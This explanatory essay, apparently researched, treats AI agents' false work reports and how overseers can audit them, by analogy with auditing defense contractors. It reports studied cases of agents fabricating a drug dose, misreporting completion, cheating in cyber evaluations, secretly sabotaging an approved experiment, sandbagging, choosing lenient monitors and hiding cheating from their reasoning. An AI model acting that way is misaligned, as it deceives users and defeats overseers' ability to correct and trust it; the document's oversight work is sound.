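Like a contractor's wrong figures, an agent's false reports can come from error, optimism or deliberate misstatement. Alfaqeeh and colleagues provide the best evidence on error. They hand-checked 256 numbers from 18 of the agent-written papers and found 53 that the evidence didn't support. Of these, 47 were real values from the wrong place, such as a standard deviation reported as an average, or the old method's result reported for the new one. One paper's figure of 1.57 for a quantum circuit's overhead came from a line recording that a step took 1.57 seconds. Only six had no source in the files, and the agent may have calculated even those without saving the results.

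Because the sample wasn't representative, the researchers also estimated the share for all the numbers in these papers. About four in five unsupported numbers were real values in the wrong place, which looks more like bad bookkeeping than invention. However, the researchers recorded where each number came from but not whether it made the agent's method look better, so the mistakes could still have mostly favored that method.

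An error can also carry over into the agent's checks. Claude Fable 5 planned a set of experiments but left four of them out of the program that ran them. It then wrote a checker that took its list of runs from that program instead of the plan. The checker reported that 41 of 41 runs were complete, and the agent relied on it in later reviews.

Optimism is probably the most common problem in long tasks. Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 runs and found that the agent had checked its own work too leniently in 58 of them. It treated a few limited tests as proof that the whole task was done, or accepted a result despite evidence against it. Such an agent may report success without any sign in the log that it had concluded otherwise, much as a manager may sincerely call half-finished software 80 percent complete.

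The best evidence of deliberate misstatement is again what the author recorded for its own purposes. In one of the broken-tool tasks, the agent searched a file for the dose of a drug, and its log read "Dose found: None". It then gave the user a specific dose with a plausible explanation. A reviewer can see what is wrong without deciding whether a model knows things the way a person does, because the agent had the search result and reported something else.

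This test works better for short tasks than for long ones. An agent that hits an error and writes its summary a few steps later is unlikely to have lost track of the error, but after 4,000 steps it may have. Guo and colleagues also offer an explanation that doesn't require any intent to deceive. Training rewards answers that look complete, and a tool's error message is only one line of text among many, so the agent carries on as if the step had worked. If this explanation is right, clearer error messages would help, but they would do little about an agent that was trying to mislead the user.

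Agents seem to invent results outright less often in research than in the broken-tool tasks. The judge found results typed into the code and presented as computed in only two of the 135 papers, and *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* describes invented results as rare. An agent that has real results has less need to make one up than an agent whose only source is missing. Lee and colleagues report that an older benchmark, MLR-Bench, found fabricated or invalid results in roughly 80 percent of tasks, but that figure includes real experiments that were badly done.

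### Admitting the act but calling it allowed

AISI studied what models say when asked directly. In its cybersecurity tests, a model must find a hidden string of characters by breaking into a simulated system, under rules that limit what it may attack and how. AISI counted breaking a rule or going outside the scope of the task as cheating, and used an automated monitor to look for it in the full record of each run.

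Every model AISI tested tried to cheat in some runs. Some searched the internet for the solution, and others attacked computers that weren't part of the exercise or probed the testing software for the answer. More capable models didn't consistently cheat more or less than weaker ones. When AISI asked the models about the cheating afterward, they didn't reliably admit it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time.

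Those answers should not all be counted as lies. Models often admitted the action but described it as allowed, and AISI thinks some may have misunderstood the rules. Suppose an agent reports, "I looked up a published solution, which the task permitted." A reviewer can use the log to confirm that the agent looked up the solution, but whether the task permitted this is a judgement that depends on how someone reads the rules. A contractor's reason for not using a cheaper quote that it has disclosed is also a judgement.

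An agent that thinks an action was allowed has little reason to mention it when asked whether it broke any rules. An overseer will learn more by asking what the agent did, such as which websites it opened and which files it changed, and then deciding whether those actions were acceptable. This doesn't help if the agent falsely denies taking an action.

An agent's claim that it had permission can also be a factual one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, describes rare cases in which the model got around a restriction by overstating what the user had authorized. The overseer can check such a claim against what the user said in the conversation, without interpreting any rules.

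The models' written reasoning didn't settle the question either, because it often didn't mention the cheating. In some runs, though, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway. If that model later reports that it thought the action was allowed, the overseer has good reason to doubt the claim.

### Agents that reported honestly

Some agents have reported bad news accurately even when they could have told a more appealing story. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two papers that researchers had agents write. The researchers read all the code and the raw exchanges with the models and found no hidden or misrepresented results. The agents started with more marketable claims and dropped them in favor of negative findings. Of the 11 people who gave their expectations, seven had thought the agent would cherry-pick its results.

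In that study, the lead agent's assistants invented or misrepresented results five times. The lead agent caught all five, and none reached the final papers. The researchers had specifically told it to double-check the assistants' work, so this is evidence both that checking helps and that some agents are honest. Two papers are too few to give a rate.

Agents may also refuse a direct request to lie. In a test from *Act As a Real Researcher (2026)*, a supervisor asked two agents to change a recorded result from 0.71 to 0.85 because it didn't fit the hypothesis. Both refused and left the file alone. One, running Claude Opus 4.7, suggested repeating the experiment and looking for bugs. But a request to falsify data is easy to recognize as misconduct, and an agent gets no such warning when a download has failed and its report is half written.

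A model can improve on one kind of honesty while getting worse on another. In its own tests, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it had completed a task. But it was less honest under pressure, and more often followed instructions to state something it knew to be false if it judged the harm to be small.

### Rewarding admissions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to train models to admit what they did wrong. After the model answers, the system asks it for a separate report, which OpenAI calls a confession. The model lists the instructions it should have followed, says whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about. A second model scores the confession only for honesty. Admitting a violation doesn't lower the score for the original answer.

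Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* why rewarding honest confessions could work even if the scoring model is easy to fool. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of solving a programming problem properly and a 50 percent chance of tricking the tests, so it earns more reward on average by tricking them. If a false denial in the confession would also succeed half the time, an honest confession earns more reward on average as long as the scorer accepts a true admission more than half the time. The scorer is likely to do so because the model can point to the trick it used.

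OpenAI tested the idea with a task in which sentences had to alternate between 12 and 18 words. The scorer was bad at counting, and the model learned to exploit this by writing "(12)" after sentences of other lengths. As training continued, the scorer caught fewer of these violations, but the model confessed to a growing share of them, eventually nearly all.

A contractor on these terms would keep the overcharge and receive a bonus for reporting it. This would be a terrible way to pay contractors, and it doesn't stop a model from cheating, though it does give the overseer better information. Raytheon's discount for cooperation had a similar purpose, but the company still had to repay the money.

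Across a set of tests designed to provoke bad behavior, a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained in this way broke an instruction and failed to confess in an average of 4.4 percent of all responses. An overseer who wants to know what share of violations go unreported also needs to know how often the model breaks instructions. If it did so in 20 percent of its responses, it would have failed to confess to 22 percent of its violations. If it did so in 50 percent, it would have failed to confess to about 9 percent of them.

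According to OpenAI, most of the missed violations came from confusion, because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake. So confessions are better at revealing shortcuts the model recognized than errors it didn't notice. They would probably not have revealed the error in the checker that reported 41 of 41 runs complete, because the agent believed the result.

In a later round of training, Barak and colleagues found that the model more often identified its bad behavior as a violation, where before it had often said it was unsure. But its reports seemed to get worse on one test, where a model that scored above 50 percent would not be deployed and so had a reason to answer badly on purpose. The trained model often admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say that it was trying to stay below the limit, so an overseer wouldn't learn why it gave them.

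Confessions also depend on what the overseer asks. Barak and colleagues warn that a model may answer honestly without revealing a problem nobody thought to ask about. The A-12's cost analyst likewise didn't volunteer her higher forecasts. In many of Barak and colleagues' comparisons, a monitor that read the model's written reasoning did better than one that read its confession, although some of those tests weren't about wrongdoing.

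In *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026) trained agents to raise an alert during covert misbehavior instead of confessing afterward. The agents raised alerts less often when their instructions described the misbehavior as routine. Training agents to report misbehavior honestly can therefore fail when they accept a description that makes their actions seem legitimate.

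### Do the tests predict ordinary use?

Most of these experiments put agents in situations that make honesty difficult, so their rates don't show how often an ordinary report is false. Even when few reports are false overall, a large share of the reports on failed tasks can be. Suppose a company gives an agent 1,000 tasks, 20 of them turn out to be impossible, and the agent hides the problem in 60 percent of those. Hiding these failures makes only 12 of the 1,000 reports false, so a user who checks a few at random will probably conclude that the agent is truthful. But someone who relies on the reports to find failed tasks will learn about only eight of the 20.

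The conditions can be unusual in other ways. In August 2026, AISI reported that agents in a cybersecurity exercise had taken 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 runs, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. It invented online identities to pressure a software developer and, when challenged, edited its earlier activity to look harmless. AISI had switched off the AI developers' cybersecurity filters, and some of the prompts contained mistakes. OpenAI, whose model took the other two actions, said the conditions didn't reflect ordinary use. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell said, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Deceiving outsiders is often part of hacking, so the incident is weak evidence of what the agent would tell its own user.

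The earth-science cases show that agents also invent data in real work, but not how often. Anthropic does give a rate for some kinds of misconduct. When it monitored its staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found the model getting around restrictions or starting assistants without permission checks in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored responses. That rate covers a few serious actions that the monitoring caught and doesn't measure how often an ordinary summary was wrong.

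Tests can also make models look too honest, because a model that suspects a test may behave better. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, examines the results for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. Anthropic examined the model's internal workings during its behavior tests and found signs in 43 percent of the transcripts that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this had influenced a real choice. The figure for Mythos 5.1 was 35 percent. The post criticizes Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behavior, so nobody outside the company can correct the results for it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) notes that finding no failures in its own tests doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

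How honestly a model reports its work can vary greatly between tasks. A blog post by Digital Applied (2026) reports that, in Anthropic's own test, Claude Fable 5 wrote dishonest summaries of its coding work 4.6 percent of the time, compared with 65.2 percent for the older Sonnet 4.6. But Fable 5 falsely claimed to have completed work in nine of its 15 research papers. The two results are compatible because the papers were far longer and contained many more statements that could be wrong. The second result is more relevant to someone who plans to give an agent a week of research.

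## Building oversight that does not rest on the agent's report

A company that gives an agent a week of research is in much the same position as a buyer with one supplier, and it can borrow several of the buyer's procedures. Those that produce evidence transfer fairly well, because an agent's work leaves a lot of it, but those that penalize dishonesty do not. An agent has no money to lose, and training, the nearest equivalent of a penalty, may change what the agent discloses rather than what it does.

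### Asking for specific statements

Under the Truth in Negotiations Act, a contractor certifies particular facts, not that its price is fair. An overseer can likewise ask an agent for statements that the overseer can check against a record, since a report that the work is "done" usually can't be checked that way.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 339 false or unsupported claims that agents made to real software developers and withdrew when challenged. In 69 percent of them, the agent overstated what its work had achieved, often after real edits and passing tests. One agent reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy" when the health check had covered an older version and the fix wasn't running yet.

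They recommend that a claim of completion include the version it covers, the conditions of the check, the supporting record and anything still unchecked. Another agent had tested a plugin with a simulated client and told the user that it should start normally, but the plugin hung. Following this recommendation, the agent would have reported that the plugin started with a simulated client and that the agent had not yet tried it with the real program.

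Specific questions can also reveal what a summary omits. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment that its team had approved. The model secretly replaced the experiment's data with zeros, so the job ran but had no effect, and then reported that the job had "COMPLETED successfully". When the project leader asked whether the run had used the approved data and whether the summary left out any local changes, the model admitted the substitution.

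One admission doesn't show that such questions usually work, and AISI found that models often fail to admit cheating when asked. A contractor also searches its files before signing a certificate because it will owe a refund if the data are wrong, while an agent has no such liability and can fill in the form without searching.

*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) tested whether a reminder would make coding agents more careful about claiming to have verified their work. A claim counted as unsupported if the agent hadn't run a relevant check after its last change. In the first phase, unsupported claims fell from 13 to 5 in 510 runs with the reminder. Over the complete runs, including work the agents resumed later, they rose from 22 to 32, though the rise could be due to chance. So an overseer gains little from a box marked "verified" unless they compare it with the log.

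An agent's admission of failure deserves more trust than its claim of success. *AgentSWE* (2026) had agents build other agents and compared their final reports with the records. All nine unsupported reports claimed completion, while the records contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial work. The numbers are small, but they fit the rule that good news from contractors with poor reporting systems needs more checking than bad news.

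### Keeping records that the agent does not write

An agent's action log, file version history and tool output are the equivalents of a contractor's payroll records. The system should store them where the agent can't edit them.

*PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation*, a 2026 case study, examined ten fixes that agents in a working system had reported. It checked whether the code the agents named existed and whether the program used it. Four of the ten failed this basic check. In two of those four, the agent had named the wrong place, so a failed check doesn't prove that the agent fixed nothing.

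Logs can also mislead. *AgentSWE* notes that a log entry marked as completed doesn't show that the files ended up in the right state. In the Gemini simulation, the computer recorded a normal run because the job had run normally, but on the wrong data. DCAA's check before payment had a similar gap, since an invoice for an overpriced soap dispenser could match its paperwork. The overseer therefore needs a record of whether the job finished and which version of each input it used.

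### Forecasting from the agent's record

An analyst who doubts a contractor's forecast can make a separate one from the contractor's past efficiency. An overseer can do the same for an agent, using the share of similar tasks on which the agent's work passed an outside check.

An agent's own estimate of its success is a poor basis for oversight. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models to predict their success on 1,140 short programming tasks, and every model overestimated it. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 harder tasks and asked a second copy of each model to review the finished work. GPT-5.2-Codex predicted 73 percent success when the true rate was 35 percent. Gemini 3 Pro predicted 77 percent against a true rate of 22 percent, and Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 61 percent against 27 percent.

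Correcting GPT's estimates using the known outcomes cut the average gap between predicted and actual success from 42 percentage points to one. But this kind of correction doesn't change which tasks look safest. When one task succeeded and another failed, GPT had rated the successful one higher only 58 percent of the time, barely better than chance. An overseer with a good record of past outcomes can therefore predict roughly how many of the next 100 tasks will fail, but not which ones.

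Updates during the work didn't help much either. Claude's confidence fell on 97 percent of tasks as the work went on, by similar amounts whether the task eventually succeeded or failed. Estimates made before the work started identified failures slightly better than reviews of the finished product did, though the difference could be chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking work reassures the reviewer. An overseer should keep the early estimate, as a buyer should keep the independent cost estimate made before the contract.

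The record has to consist of outcomes that someone other than the agent checked. One agent in *ResearchGym* (2026) wrote that its system was "in strong state" when its average score was about 17, against 3,395 for the standard method. A record built from such statements would overstate the agent's performance, just as a cost performance index (CPI) overstates a contractor's when managers claim credit for more work than was finished.

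The procedure breaks down most easily when the agent changes. A factory usually keeps most of its workers from one year to the next, but an AI developer may replace a model within months. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. If so, judging them by their predecessors' records would overestimate how often they cheat. The next model could cheat more often than its predecessor's record suggests, so overseers should check each new version closely at first and start a new record for it, with short and long tasks kept separate.

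### Testing the result and the process

DCMA reviews a contractor's reporting system, and a program office can inspect the work itself. An overseer of agents needs both kinds of check. In one experiment in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026), all 122 labels that agents delivered were correct, but 16 responses misreported facts and 11 others exceeded the agent's permissions, and testing only the results would have missed all 27.

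The opposite failure is an orderly process that produces a wrong result. In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026), an agent carried out tasks in business software and almost always reported success. It got an error message when its code was faulty, but usually none when it made a bad business decision. In one case it invented a rule that LED boards should be stored in the fridge if damaged, and the code ran without errors.

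A useful test is one that a wrong answer would fail. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) tells its checking model to work out the expected answer from the original requirements, without reusing the agent's method. It also tells the checker not to repeat the agent's mistake or accept a weaker test, such as whether the output has the right format. Claude Fable 5's checker, which took its list of experiments from the program that had left four out, would not have met this standard.

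Approval of an agent's process should also expire sooner than approval of a contractor's. A plant's procedures may last for years, but a change to an agent's model, instructions or tools can alter its process, so the overseer should repeat the review after each such change.

### AI monitors as auditors

Few people will read a log of 4,000 steps, so overseers will often use another model to check the agent. Yang and colleagues built such a monitor with GPT-6 Astra. It caught 87 percent of the false claims in their sample, and 91 percent of its alarms were correct. The same model caught only 60 percent when they simply asked it to find unfaithful claims. A monitor can be accurate enough to show an overseer where to look, but an overseer who relied on this one alone would accept about one false claim in eight.

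Monitors can share an agent's blind spots, even when different companies trained them. When Kaddour and colleagues asked models from three companies to predict which tasks would succeed, all three agreed on 87 percent of the tasks, and only 13 percent of those agreements were correct. When told to look for bugs in finished work, the models agreed on only 44 percent of the tasks, but 38 percent of those agreements were correct. An overseer should therefore ask monitors to find faults and shouldn't count three favorable opinions as three independent audits.

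A model may also judge its own work too kindly. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate actions for risk or correctness. The models tended to rate an action more favorably when it appeared earlier in the conversation as their own. In one test, this made a monitor five times as likely to approve a code change that followed malicious instructions hidden in the files. Simply telling a model that it had written the code had little effect.

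Having the model judge the work in a fresh conversation takes little effort and largely avoids the bias. It doesn't remove mistakes that come from shared training, so for important work the overseer should also use a different model and some checks that involve no model. Khullar and colleagues add that developers often test monitors on fixed examples from other sources, which can make a monitor look better than it will be when it judges its own actions.

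An agent shouldn't choose its own auditor. In *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), models that could choose among monitors tended to pick the most lenient and justified the choice as efficient. A human team with a deadline has a similar temptation. If the people who want to release a product also choose the monitor and decide how many alarms are too many, they can get a clean result without telling anyone to ignore a problem. Someone who doesn't gain from the release should make those decisions.

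Pressure for speed can weaken an audit, as DCAA's record shows, and AI evaluators face the same pressure. AISI warns that faster releases may leave outside evaluators too little time to verify their results. Checking for cheating already adds work, and cheating significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by the independent evaluator METR.

Clean results can also lead an overseer to check less, as they did at DCAA, and to drop the human checks that could catch what the monitor misses. To prevent this, people should keep examining a random sample of work, including work the monitor passed, and regularly test the monitor on cases with known violations. AISI tested its monitor on cheating that people had already identified, and it treats the monitor's counts as minimums. It also reviews transcripts by hand before publishing results about what models can do.

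### Penalties can change what an agent discloses

A contractor's managers can hear about the Raytheon settlement and decide not to take the same risk, even if they have never been caught themselves. A penalty in training instead adjusts the model to make whatever the grader penalized less likely. If the grader penalizes the model when it admits cheating, the model may learn to leave out the admission.

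Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives an example from a small training run that was not part of any production model. A penalty for shortcuts had also affected what the model wrote in its reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results:

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about cheating in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Signs of cheating in the solutions | Rose by 26% |
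| Share of cheating that the model didn't mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

An overseer who counted how often the model openly discussed shortcuts would have thought it was improving. If the 26 percent rise reflects an equal rise in cheating, unmentioned cheating became about four times as common. In a comparable run without the penalty on its reasoning, the model talked about cheating roughly as often at the end as at the start, which is good evidence that the penalty made the model discuss it less.

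The same thing could happen in a firm if the Department fined contractors whenever an internal memo predicted an overrun. Managers would soon stop writing such memos, the overruns would continue, and investigators would lose their best evidence of what the managers had believed. The written reasoning in Google's run had become less useful by the end, but it still had value because the model mentioned almost two thirds of its cheating.

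OpenAI had found a similar effect in 2025. According to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026), a monitor that read a model's reasoning caught 95 percent of one kind of cheating, while a monitor that saw only actions caught 60 percent. When researchers penalized another model's reasoning, the model still cheated, though less often, and stopped writing about it. Even a penalty with a different purpose can have this effect. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a model trained with a common penalty that keeps it close to its earlier version learned to cheat while its reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem.

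Yang and colleagues warn that training an agent against an imperfect detector of false claims could likewise teach it to evade the detector. They cite a model that learned to add assurances of success to its output, which raised its scores but not its accuracy.

Developers can still penalize bad work, but they should base the penalty on the results and the action log, and leave the agent's reasoning and admissions out of the score. They can also reward honest admissions separately, as OpenAI did with confessions. Even a penalty for cheating directly affects only the cases the grader catches, and those it misses may still earn a reward. A company that uses an agent without training it doesn't have this problem. It can reject the work, limit the agent's permissions or check more of the next job.

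### Full logs and repeatable runs

In some ways an agent is easier to audit than a firm. The overseer can record every action without a subpoena and doesn't have to rely on key employees who may retire before the audit. The overseer can also run the same task again to see whether the agent behaves the same way. The Navy couldn't do this with the A-12 program, whose managers had ignored the forecasts.

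Lynch and colleagues ran the simulation 20 times with each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 runs and hid what it had done in 11. Only one other model hid anything, and it did so in one run. An overseer who watched only one Gemini run would have had a 45 percent chance of seeing no concealment.

However, a repeated run may not match the original, because a model can respond differently each time and the files and websites it used may have changed. Yang and colleagues couldn't restore the original working environments from the transcripts, so some claims remained unresolved. In 12 of the 20 runs, Gemini also wrote that it might be in a test, and suspecting this can change how a model behaves. It hid its actions in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, so suspicion doesn't clearly explain the concealment, but there are too few runs to rule it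 out.

Full logs have limits too. An overseer depends on an agent's written reasoning to learn why it did something, and that reasoning may cover less of the agent's thinking in future. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (September 2026) quoted a report that OpenAI's Astra would use a technique called recurrent depth, which lets a model work outside the usual sequence of written steps. An outside auditor may also need the developer's permission to see the reasoning, and the developer benefits if the audit finds no problems.

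Thousands of copies of one AI model can share the same flaw, whereas two contractors usually have different weaknesses. This makes a missed flaw more harmful, but a developer who finds the flaw can fix it in every copy.

### Checking 400 components

Suppose a company asks an agent to move its software components from an old framework to a new one. The agent reports that it has moved 400 components and that all tests pass. A manager who reads this will probably also conclude that the software works as before and is ready for release. The overseer should check each of these four claims separately.

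| Statement | Type | What to check it against |
|---|---|---|
| There were 400 components to move | Fact | A list the company made before the work began |
| All 400 now use the new framework | Fact | An automated search of the final code |
| All tests pass | Fact | The company's own test run on the final version |
| The tests are the same as before | Fact | The version history, including any removed or skipped tests |
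| The tests cover what matters | Judgement | A count of components that the tests exercise, and an engineer's review |
| The components work as they did before | Judgement | The old and new versions running on the same inputs |
| The software is ready for release | Judgement | The company's release criteria |

The overseer can ask for the facts behind a judgement, as with cost or pricing data under the U.S. Code. For example, it can ask how many components the tests exercise. If the answer is 250, the passing tests provide almost no evidence about the other 150. Similarly, an audit standard from the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of US public companies, treats managers' written statements as evidence but not as a substitute for the auditor's own procedures.

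Software can check the four factual statements for all 400 components, so those checks need no sampling. Comparing old and new behavior takes an engineer's time. Suppose 20 of the components handle payments or passwords. The engineer should compare all of those, because one failure could do serious harm, and then pick 60 of the other 380 at random. If 19 of the 380 (5 percent) are faulty, the sample has about a 3.5 percent chance of missing them all. If only four are faulty, that chance is about 50 percent, which is why sampling isn't enough for the payment and password components. At half an hour each, the 80 comparisons would take about 40 hours.

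The overseer should choose the sample after the agent has finished. Knowing how the agent did the work also helps the overseer decide what to sample. If the agent converted 300 components with one script, a mistake in the script may appear in many of them, so a small sample will probably reveal it. Components that the agent changed one by one can each have a different mistake, so they should make up more of the sample.

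Now suppose the agent listed the tests it ran for each component, and the log shows that one of the tests in the sample never ran. This is more serious than a faulty component, because the agent made a false statement about its own work, and other statements in the report may also be false. The overseer should stop accepting any statement in the report that no separate record supports, and check the log for listed tests that never ran across all 400 components.

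The next step is to find the cause. If the agent's script skipped one folder, the overseer can list the affected components, have them redone and draw a new sample from the rest. If nobody can find the cause, one false statement in a sample of 60 suggests about six among the 380, but there could easily be 20 or more, so the overseer should check all 380 or reject the work. Asking the agent to correct only the false statement found in the sample would repeat DCAA's mistake of helping a contractor fix its estimates and then approving the corrected versions.

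One false statement doesn't prove that the agent meant to deceive, unless the log shows that it saw the test had not run and then reported a pass. If the agent had disclosed the missing test, the overseer would have an unfinished component but no new reason to distrust the report. Either way, the job should go into the agent's record as it stood when the agent first called it finished, before any corrections.
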